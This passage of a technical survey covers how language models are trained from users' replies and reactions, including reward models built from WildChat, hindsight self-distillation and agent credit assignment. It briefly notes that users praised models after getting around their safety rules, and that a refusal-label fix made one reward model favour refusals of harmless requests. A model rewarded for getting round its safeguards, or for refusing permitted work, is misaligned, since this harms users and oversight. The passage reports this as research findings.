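The third stage fails in states where every action has the same chance of success. Suppose an assistant has misunderstood a request so badly that none of its ten possible replies can satisfy the user. The user's next message gives no clue to which reply it followed, so each reply keeps a probability of 0.1. The same is true in a state where all ten replies would delight the user. The algorithm can detect that the last action makes no difference, but it can't distinguish a hopeless state from an ideal one.

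This would hardly matter for a single decision, because all choices would be equally good. Over many steps, however, the agent has to choose whether to steer towards such a state or away from it. That choice depends on the state's value, $c$, which the designer must supply. Zhang and colleagues argue that such states are usually failures, such as a generic "I don't know", so the designer can set $c$ to 0.

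That is reasonable for dead ends, but the theory uses the same $c$ for all states of this kind, including one where the assistant has asked such good questions that any of its remaining replies would please the user. With $c=0$, the algorithm would learn to avoid that state.

The regret over $T$ interactions grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, provided that a standard prediction component also learns quickly enough. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many interactions, compared with eight times in the single-step case, because extra exploration is needed to find the last states and collect reactions there. Nobody has yet shown whether a faster rate is possible.

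In a small simulated test, the agent had to choose the right action out of five, three times in a row. Each right choice worked 90% of the time, so the best possible average reward was 0.9³, or about 0.73. For 30% of the simulated users, the signals for success and failure were reversed. After 40,000 interactions, not counting those used to learn the meaning of the signals, the average reward was about 0.70. The agent had received the correct value of $c$, which was 0.

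The other test used about 3,700 requests to book restaurants or cinema tickets. The agent first chose one of three questions and then one of five bookings, and its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. The requests came from existing collections of dialogues, but a language model wrote the user's answers and final reactions, again with instructions to sound satisfied or dissatisfied. The researchers had to replace the first stage of the algorithm with random choices of questions and bookings for the first 500 requests, because every conversation is a different state and the agent can't practise reaching each one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version they tested.

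It is also unclear how much the agent learned from the statistical pattern of reactions. The model that interpreted them started as Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, and was prompted to check whether the user's feedback was consistent with the booking. Such a model can often recognise a complaint about a wrong date without any training on reactions.

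## Rewards extracted from conversations with language models (2024–2026)

A pretrained language model can often infer from a user's reply whether an answer was good, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what each reply is worth, collect ratings to calibrate a decoder, or assume that random answers usually fail. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) still relied on hand-chosen signs of quality, such as whether the user quit the conversation after a chatbot's message. The paper calls these signs coarse proxies, and its sentiment classifiers struggled with very short messages. From 2024 on, several groups instead prompted a language model to judge from the conversation what the user had thought of the answer.

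### A model that learns from its own users

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested this with a game in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. A person and a language model see the same ten abstract shapes, made from tangram puzzle pieces, in different orders. Only the person knows which three to five are targets. The person describes the targets in writing, the model selects or deselects shapes, and they win if the model has selected exactly the targets within 20 turns. The shapes are hard to describe (one could be seen as a bat or a lowercase w), so people tend to give instructions bit by bit and comment on the model's choices as they go.

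The method, called ReSpect, alternates between playing and training. After each round of games, the model reviews its own moves and is prompted to judge whether the person's next message was positive or negative feedback. The model is Idefics2-8B, which is small by current standards, and it gets no help from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues argue that this can work because replies such as "great" or "not again" mean much the same in any task, so a model that plays badly can still recognise them.

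In one version, a positive reply gives a reward $R$ of 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The parameters $\theta$ then change in the direction

$$c\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the move and $x$ is the game so far. Apart from the factor $c$, this is the update rule of COACH, with a decoded message in place of a button press. For negative rewards, $c$ is the move's current probability divided by its probability when the model made it. Without this factor, the agent could go on lowering $\log P$ for ever, because it falls towards minus infinity as a move becomes rarer. With it, the push fades as the move disappears.

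A simpler version worked better. It ignores negative replies and trains the model to imitate the moves it made that people reacted to positively. Over six rounds of about 330 games each, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. Pairs of people always won. To check whether the rise came from people getting better at the game, the researchers brought the original model back for the last round, and it won only 33%. Negative replies may have helped less because they rule out one move among many without indicating a better one.

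When the model classed a reply as positive, human annotators considered it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. But this game makes replies unusually easy to interpret, because both players have the same goal and each move either brings them closer to it or doesn't. The researchers also told the model in its prompt that words such as "undo" are typical of negative feedback and that moving on to the next stage is a good sign. The second hint would be less reliable for a chatbot, whose users may move on because they have given up.

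### What people write back to a chatbot

The main source of real replies is WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used the language model GPT-4o to sort the users' messages:

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
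| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages are retries with feedback.

Players of Sophie's Kitchen and the trainers in Knox and Stone's work mostly gave praise, but they had agreed to teach an agent. WildChat's users want something done and often leave once they have it, so a system that learns from their replies gets few clear examples of success.

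The amount of feedback also depends on what counts as feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a different language model to look for explicit signs of approval or disapproval in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. Jin and colleagues classed 36% of follow-ups as retries with feedback, about twice as many. One of their examples helps explain the difference. A user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, and then asks how that world's social classes see it. They count the second question as feedback because the first answer could have covered it, but a satisfied user might have asked it too. Their classifier also compared only the user's messages, without seeing the answer between them.

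*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned such replies into training data. GPT-4 checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. An earlier project had derived these criteria from conversations that users had labelled with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The annotators agreed with one another about as well.

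When a user complains about an answer, that answer becomes the rejected one in a preference pair. GPT-4 then summarises what the user wanted and follows that summary to write the preferred answer. This produced 20,281 pairs for training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). No user saw the new answers, so using the pairs assumes that GPT-4 interpreted the complaint correctly and fixed what was wrong.

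Small models that train on GPT-4's answers would probably improve even if the users' complaints were worthless. Shi and colleagues therefore trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts for which GPT-4 wrote and judged the answers, without any users. They compared the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against a reference. The length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with WildFeedback and to 32.5% with UltraFeedback. The gap was similar for Llama 3, but Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback. When each model, rather than GPT-4, wrote the answers it trained on, all three did better with WildFeedback. The complaints seem to have helped, but by much less than the total gain.

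### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction

The method of Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, is called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). It also uses what people wrote in earlier conversations. A language model condenses each user's past messages into up to five points about how that user likes to be answered, for example with plenty of statistics. The researchers call this summary a persona. They then tested two ways of making pairs of better and worse answers:

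- *Rewrites from follow-ups.* If a user retries with feedback, the model revises the answer that the feedback was about. The revision counts as better than the original.
- *Ranking by a reward model.* Many requests get no feedback. For these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one with the persona in view. The highest and lowest scorers form the pair.

Training uses DPO with the persona as an additional input. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the DPO scores of the better and the worse answer, the loss is

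$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}}$$

At the start, the model hasn't changed, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely widens the gap between the scores, and a gap of 1 reduces the loss to 0.31. Because the persona is part of the input, the model can learn to be brief with people who like brevity without becoming brief with everyone.

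To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were going to train. The users' feedback in the training data is therefore paired with answers they never read.

For the main test, the researchers set aside conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's model o3 judged whether each user would prefer the new model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often the new model won, along with its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

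| Training | Against ChatGPT's answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites from follow-ups | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Ranking without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Ranking with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Giving the model trained on rewrites a persona during the test as well raised its 52.0% to 54.9%.

The baselines achieved most of these gains. Training on new answers written without knowledge of the complaint improved the result against ChatGPT by about 14 points, and the feedback added another 6. On AlpacaEval 2, where the questions come without a user history, feedback and personas made almost no difference. Ten human evaluators preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time, but they didn't compare them with the baselines.

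A separate experiment on mathematics used simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions in which human annotators had marked the wrong steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on rewrites that responded to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Evidently, feedback that locates a mistake helps even if it doesn't correct it. But real users wouldn't always find the first wrong step, as the simulated users did.

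RLHI also depends on an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which its developers trained on annotated comparisons from people other than the users. RLHI uses it to rank the 64 candidates and to discard rewrites that score below the original answer. Further rules remove pairs if the worse answer is very short or scores very badly, or if the two scores are far apart, because such pairs often come from unclear requests. Without filtering, the gain from the rewrites fell from about 23 points to 2.5 on the users' conversations, and from 17.7 points to 3.3 on standard benchmarks.

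The variety of users is an advantage that doesn't come from Athene. Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than training on a similar amount of data from only ten.

### A reward model made from replies

WildReward, developed by Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University, is a reward model trained on replies instead of annotated comparisons. The language model gpt-oss-120b reads each follow-up message in WildChat and places it on one of five levels:

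1. The user rejects the answer ("This is wrong").
2. The user points out an error or a missed instruction ("I asked for Python, not C++").
3. The message is neutral or unclear.
4. The user builds on the answer with evident interest.
5. The user is clearly satisfied ("Perfect answer").

In the labelling prompt, the researchers ask for strong evidence and warn against assuming that people are satisfied because they stay on topic. They then discard the neutral messages and renumber the other levels from 1 to 4. About 186,000 examples remain, each with a conversation, a request, an answer and a level.

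Not all of these levels come from what the user wrote. Because praise is rare, the researchers relabel a neutral case as positive if its request closely resembles one that got a positive reaction within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive examples, or 29%, and seemed right in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. When the user's message is unclear, the prompt also allows the language model, gpt-oss-120b, to label the answer good or bad based on its own judgment.

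Let $y$ be the level. For $k = 1$, 2 and 3, the reward model learns to predict the probability that $y$ is above $k$. This technique, called ordinal regression, uses only the order of the levels and doesn't assume that they are equally far apart. The reward for an answer is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. This last formula gives every step the same value, so moving from an outright rejection to a correction is worth as much as moving from interest to clear satisfaction. The researchers chose this equal spacing rather than inferring it from users.

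A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers to a request is better, so its scores for different requests may not be comparable. WildReward scores answers to every request against the same four levels. It was better than the usual reward models at predicting whether users in 948 other WildChat cases had reacted well or badly, although these cases came from the same labelling process and were then checked manually.

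The table compares the larger WildReward model (8 billion parameters) with eight reward models trained on annotated comparisons. The figures are percentages of correct judgements, except for PPE Correctness, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Eight other reward models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5 to 80.0 |
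| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 to 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 to 70.2 |

WildReward ranks near the bottom on RewardBench but leads on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from the base model. WildReward is built on Qwen3, which is newer than the models underlying the other eight reward models, and nobody trained Qwen3 on annotated comparisons as a control.

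Training with WildReward's scores also improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising its average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with scores from ArmoRM, one of the eight other reward models, raised it to 60.4.

A correction to about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data, largely determined how the reward model WildReward treats refusals. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers decided that such complaints shouldn't count against the answer. Without the correction, the smaller version of WildReward scored a justified refusal higher in 28.5% of test cases; with it, the figure was 90.4%. But for harmless requests, the share of cases in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

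### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic about learning from these messages. They labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. These errors are partly due to the choice of model, since a manual check of gpt-oss-120b's labels for WildReward found few mistakes in the clearly positive and negative classes.

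Even a classifier that identifies praise correctly can reward the wrong behaviour. Some of the conversations came from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly test chatbots. There, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users sincerely praised the model when they succeeded.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether using the content of a complaint leads to better answers. For requests that had drawn complaints, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the request alone and another using the old answer and the complaint. On LMSYS, a reward model rated the answer informed by the complaint higher 48% of the time when its context included the complaint, and 19% of the time when its context was only the original request.

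Then they trained two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. Before this training, Vicuna scored 6.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. After training on data from WildChat, it scored 6.38 with answers written from scratch and 6.86 with answers informed by complaints. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, its score rose from 26.0 to 28.0 with answers from scratch but fell to 23.4 with the informed ones. One possible reason for the drop is that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows detailed instructions less closely.

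The complaints may have had value despite the 19% figure. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe suits this user better, but it isn't a better answer to the original request, and a reward model given only that request has no basis for scoring it higher. Training on the pair of recipes could teach the model to leave out the cheese for everyone. In the paper's sample of complaints and requests for changes from real conversations, a language model judged only 47.9% relevant to every user with the same question.

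Filtering deals with part of this problem. RLHI keeps a rewrite only if it scores at least as well as the original. Both its reward model and the trained model are also given the user's persona, so they can treat a vegan differently from other users. WildReward drops unclear messages and unjustified complaints about refusals. With its filter, RLHI gained more from rewrites based on feedback than from answers written from scratch, but most of the benefit disappeared without the filter. Both results are consistent with feedback that mixes useful information with a lot of misleading material.

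A filter can also remove useful corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then tried to improve the answer, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. They also ran the test with real complaints. The figures show how often the revision fixed the problem:

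| Model and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

A language model decided whether each problem was fixed. Its verdicts matched a human check well on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the last two rows are rough estimates.

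The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the better revision in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, it chose the corrected revision in only 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B had. It had little trouble with planted errors, where it compared a damaged answer with the otherwise identical original. But revisions differ in many ways at once, and those written without feedback tended to contain more style changes, which seem to have interfered with its judgments.

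If reward models have the same weakness, RLHI's filter throws away some of the corrections that only users could have supplied. The test that showed that filtering helps also used a language model as the judge, so it might not reveal this loss. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, and nobody has yet measured how many good corrections such a filter rejects.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide up each user message instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. They have a language model split the message into separate points and check, for each one, whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. If so, the point should change the default behaviour of the model being trained. "I said no dairy" passes this test if the request ruled out dairy. A wish for a vegan version of an ordinary pasta recipe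 doesn't, so a second component learns when to apply such optional preferences. An unrelated request for a poem leads to no update. The default behaviour changes through a form of training that needs no reward model, as in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). Separating optional preferences from requirements keeps the trained model from giving everyone vegan recipes, provided that the language model correctly identifies what the original request required.

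### Users who don't reply

Most answers get no useful reaction, and these cases can mislead a system too. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model signals such as copying an answer. They assume that people copy an answer only if they are satisfied with it and also happen to be inclined to copy it.

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's factual answers, and the same share are satisfied with its small talk. Half of the satisfied users copy a factual answer, but only 5% copy small talk, so the copying rates are 40% and 4%. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will give the small talk a very low score, although 79% of the people who didn't copy it were satisfied.

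Wang and colleagues train one network to predict satisfaction and another to predict the inclination to copy. They prove that the resulting reward model is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the possible combinations, such as "satisfied but not inclined to copy", are correct. This condition is hard to meet because a copying rate of 40% fits both 80% satisfaction with a 50% inclination to copy and 50% satisfaction with an 80% inclination, so separating the two requires something besides the rate. In the experiments, the researchers used existing ratings to simulate who would react, so the results don't show how well the method separates satisfaction from the inclination to copy in real users.

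Developers of at least one chat system in everyday use have been cautious with such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict various user reactions. The developers kept only two, which predict whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether the user will continue the conversation. They used these predictions to select answers for further training, and they consider how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open research question.

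## Learning directly from the user's next message (2026)

The methods in the previous section mostly turn a user's message into a number or use it to write a better answer. A more direct approach compares the probability a language model assigned to each word of its answer when writing it with the probability the same model assigns to that word after reading the user's reply. If the reply suggests that a word was a mistake, the word's probability falls, and training makes the model less likely to use it in future. This approach needs no reward model or rewritten answer, but it works only if the user's message shows what was wrong and the model interprets it correctly.

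### The hindsight policy

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues developed this approach in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Let $x$ be the conversation up to the user's request, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. The model's ordinary policy is $\pi(y \mid x)$. The hindsight policy $\pi(y \mid x, o)$ is the same model with the next message added to its prompt, along with an instruction to use that message as a guide. The model doesn't write a second answer. It goes through the first one and recalculates the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The advantage of token $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

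$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05. The comma's advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its advantage is about +0.12. Training applies COACH's update to each token, with the advantage in place of the trainer's feedback, so the comma becomes less likely and "YES" more likely. A thumbs-down for the whole answer would have made the correct "YES" less likely too.

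On average, the update moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards those of the hindsight policy. Training one model to imitate another's probabilities is called distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method self-distillation because the model imitates itself, given the user's next message. If the model already answers as it would after seeing that message, the two sets of probabilities match and the update does not change them.

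A change of topic should also have little effect, because it gives the model no reason to revise its earlier answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues checked this by plotting the advantages for 24 exchanges. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. But a model that learns from many users at once may start writing formal emails for everyone.

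### Does it maximise satisfaction?

The paper includes a proposition that self-distillation implicitly maximises the user's latent reward. It rests on two idealised assumptions:

$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y)$$

Here $r(x,y,o)$ is the reward to the user if message $o$ follows answer $y$, and $p(o \mid x)$ is the probability of the message before anyone knows the answer. The first assumption is that people tend to choose messages that lead to a higher reward. The second is that the language model treats the message as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. If $r(x,y)$ is the average reward over the messages a user might send after answer $y$, the average log-ratio for the whole answer is

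$$\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $Z(x,y)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y,o)}$ over messages drawn from $p(o \mid x)$.

The proposition is weaker than it sounds because $Z$ depends on the answer. Suppose one answer is 5 points better than another whatever the user writes next. Then $r$ is 5 points higher, but so is $\log Z$, and the two answers have the same average advantage. Maximising the advantage maximises satisfaction only if $Z$ is about the same for every answer.

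The assumption about Bayes' rule also implies that training can reinforce the mistakes users complain about. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "YES" or "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about 90% of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. After a complaint, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the long answer from 50% to 99%, so training would make that answer more likely. Real language models usually lower it instead, because they are prompted to follow the user's message, so the method works for a reason that the proposition leaves out. The paper offers the proposition only as an intuition.

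A more modest premise comes from *UPSHIFT* (2026), which concerns a different way of adapting a model to its user. Let $R_u$ be user $u$'s satisfaction, and let $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ be the answers before and after a message that contains feedback. The premise is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x)\big] > 0$$

In other words, feedback leads to a better answer on average, even with misunderstandings and users who change their minds. Self-distillation similarly needs the model to give better answers when it can see the user's message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments support this, since revisions fixed more problems when the model had the user's complaint.

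### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contain about 50,000 user replies to answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had generated the answers, so each model calculated advantages for words that another model had generated. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, Arena-Hard uses difficult requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

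| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

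Qwen3-4B's score in maths and coding fell by 1.2 points, and no other score fell by more than 0.1. Most of the gains are small, but Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. Imitating GPT's answers doesn't explain the gains, since ordinary training on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9.

WildFeedback contains about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected for signs of feedback. When trained instead on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B improved about half as much on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, and its maths and coding score fell by 0.6 points. So the method can work with uninformative messages in the data, but selecting conversations improves the results.

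Li and colleagues got weaker results when they tested self-distillation as a competitor to their own method on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback. Self-distillation on whole messages raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered that of Ministral 3 14B from 49.8 to 48.7. When the hindsight policy was given only the parts of a message that every correct answer would have to satisfy, the scores were 51.9 and 51.4. This version also had a loss term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. The difference suggests that whole messages contain material that a model shouldn't learn as a general rule.

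The simulated feedback in that test was also unusually good. A language model judged that 97.0% of the simulated tasks included feedback that was relevant, specific, and practical and that identified a problem, compared with 50.4% of tasks from real conversations.

How much a model learns also depends on how precisely the feedback locates a mistake. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a second model criticised a solver's reasoning step by step, which few chatbot users do. Self-distillation with these comments beat self-distillation with a reference solution by 5.3 percentage points, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.1. The comments changed the solver's probabilities mainly where the reasoning had gone wrong.

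### Adapting to one user

A model that serves one person can learn that person's tastes without imposing them on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who wanted them short, casual and suitable for beginners. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, played this user and judged the results. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 messages, and more than 95% after 200. The trained model did at least as well as the original model did when its prompt described the user's preferences. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 messages, the trained model adapted to them.

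In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 messages for each, and retained the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, because the smaller models had become unreliable in this role.

These simulated users were told to comment briefly, and only on the preferences in their profile, so almost every message gave clear feedback on style. In WildChat, by contrast, about 40% of messages simply make a new request. The judge was also told to ignore factual correctness, so the win rates don't measure whether the summaries remained accurate.

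In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with three models, again with simulated users, and found average win rates between 84.5% and 89.0% for plain self-distillation. They object that nobody can tell which preferences such a model has learned. In their version, the model also writes its guesses about the user in notes that a person can read, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence accumulates. The model has these notes both before and after it sees the next message. With both the notes and a summary of past conversations, the average win rates rose modestly, to between 88.2% and 92.1%.

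### OpenClaw-RL

A message such as "thanks, looks good" shows that an answer was acceptable but gives no reason to change particular words. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines self-distillation with an ordinary reward. The system is named after OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers. After each of the agent's turns, a judge model reads what happened next and does two things:

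1. It votes +1, 0 or −1 on the turn. The system asks it several times and takes the majority vote as the reward.
2. It decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction, and if so, condenses it into a short hint. "You should have checked the file first" would earn a vote of −1 and also provide a hint.

The agent's own model then recalculates its probabilities with the hint in the prompt, as the hindsight policy does with the whole message. Both signals enter a single loss for each token,

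$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}} + \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}}$$

If the judge finds no correction, only the vote counts.

A bad hint can change the probabilities drastically and make training unstable. When there are several candidate hints, the system chooses the one that changes the model's set of most likely tokens the least. It also caps the size of each log-ratio. In the main experiment the cap was 1, so the comma's −2.3 would have counted as −1.

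Answering, judging and training run separately, so the user can keep working while the model learns. In the experiment, the system updated the model after every 16 samples.

Language models played the three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The table shows how many sessions it took until the agent's first response satisfied a user's preference three times in a row, averaged over the three users and five trials. It gives results both for one model shared by all the users and for a separate model for each. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that store information from past sessions instead of retraining the model.

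| Method | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints clearly worked better together than either did alone. But with a separate model for each user, training took as long as storing notes. The advantage appeared only when the users shared a model. These users had compatible wishes and gave the agent different kinds of work, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if two people wanted opposite styles for the same task.

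The choice of tokens used to calculate a hint's effect matters for self-distillation in general. Wang and colleagues used the four tokens that the model considered most likely at each position. When they used only the token that the model had written, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, the average rose from 10.3 sessions to 31.0. The two projects differed in their tasks and the rest of their training, but the result suggests that the simpler calculation discards much of the information in a correction.

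The preferences in this experiment were also easy to check and simpler than most real users' preferences. For example, grading under 100 tokens counted as too short, and bold text counted as a sign of AI writing.

### Which part of a conversation gets the credit?

When an agent handles a customer's request in many steps, a single reward at the end gives every step the same credit. Agents trained this way had treated each user message only as context for their next action. In August 2026, Zhao, Wen and colleagues proposed in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* that the message also be used as evidence about the agent's most recent work.

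The method groups everything the agent does between two user messages into one segment. A reaction to the segment counts as +1 if the user confirms something, supplies information the agent asked for or closes the conversation. It counts as −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and as 0 if the reaction is vague. The agent tries each task several times, and the method compares the reactions at the same point in the different attempts. The total advantage of segment $q$ in attempt $k$ is

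$$A_{k,q} = A_k^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\, A_{k,q}^{\text{reaction}}$$

The first term reflects whether the task succeeded, and the second whether the reaction was better or worse than in the other attempts. Only differences between reactions count, so the second term is zero if every attempt gets a confirmation at this point. This prevents the kind of problem that generous praise caused for Knox and Stone's agents. In one training run, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%, but uniform approval added nothing to the agent's reward.

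The researchers trained two models on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, then tested them on nine sets of tasks that also included telephone support and banking. Compared with training on the outcome alone, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one, over three training runs each. The largest gains were in telephone support, where the larger model's success rate on one test rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. In these tasks, customers have to change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their messages show whether the agent's instructions worked. Some results for shops got worse.

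To find out whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered them in single training runs of the smaller model:

| Reactions in training | Success, all nine sets | Success, telephone support |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the preceding segment | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Moved by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

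The reactions helped only when they had the right sign and went to the right segment. Most work on user feedback does not include a test this strict. However, a language model played the customers, and training used a hidden label, such as "challenge" or "confirm", that the model produced with each message. Real customers provide no such labels, so a deployed system would have to infer them from the text. The method still relies on a designed reward, because a program checks whether each task succeeded.

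### Products that train on users' reactions

Simulating a computer is easier than simulating the person who uses it, which is one reason for companies to learn from real users. The company behind the code editor Cursor has described two systems that do this. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. Its model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how acceptances and rejections become rewards.

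In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the probability that the programmer accepts a suggestion, showing it has an expected reward of

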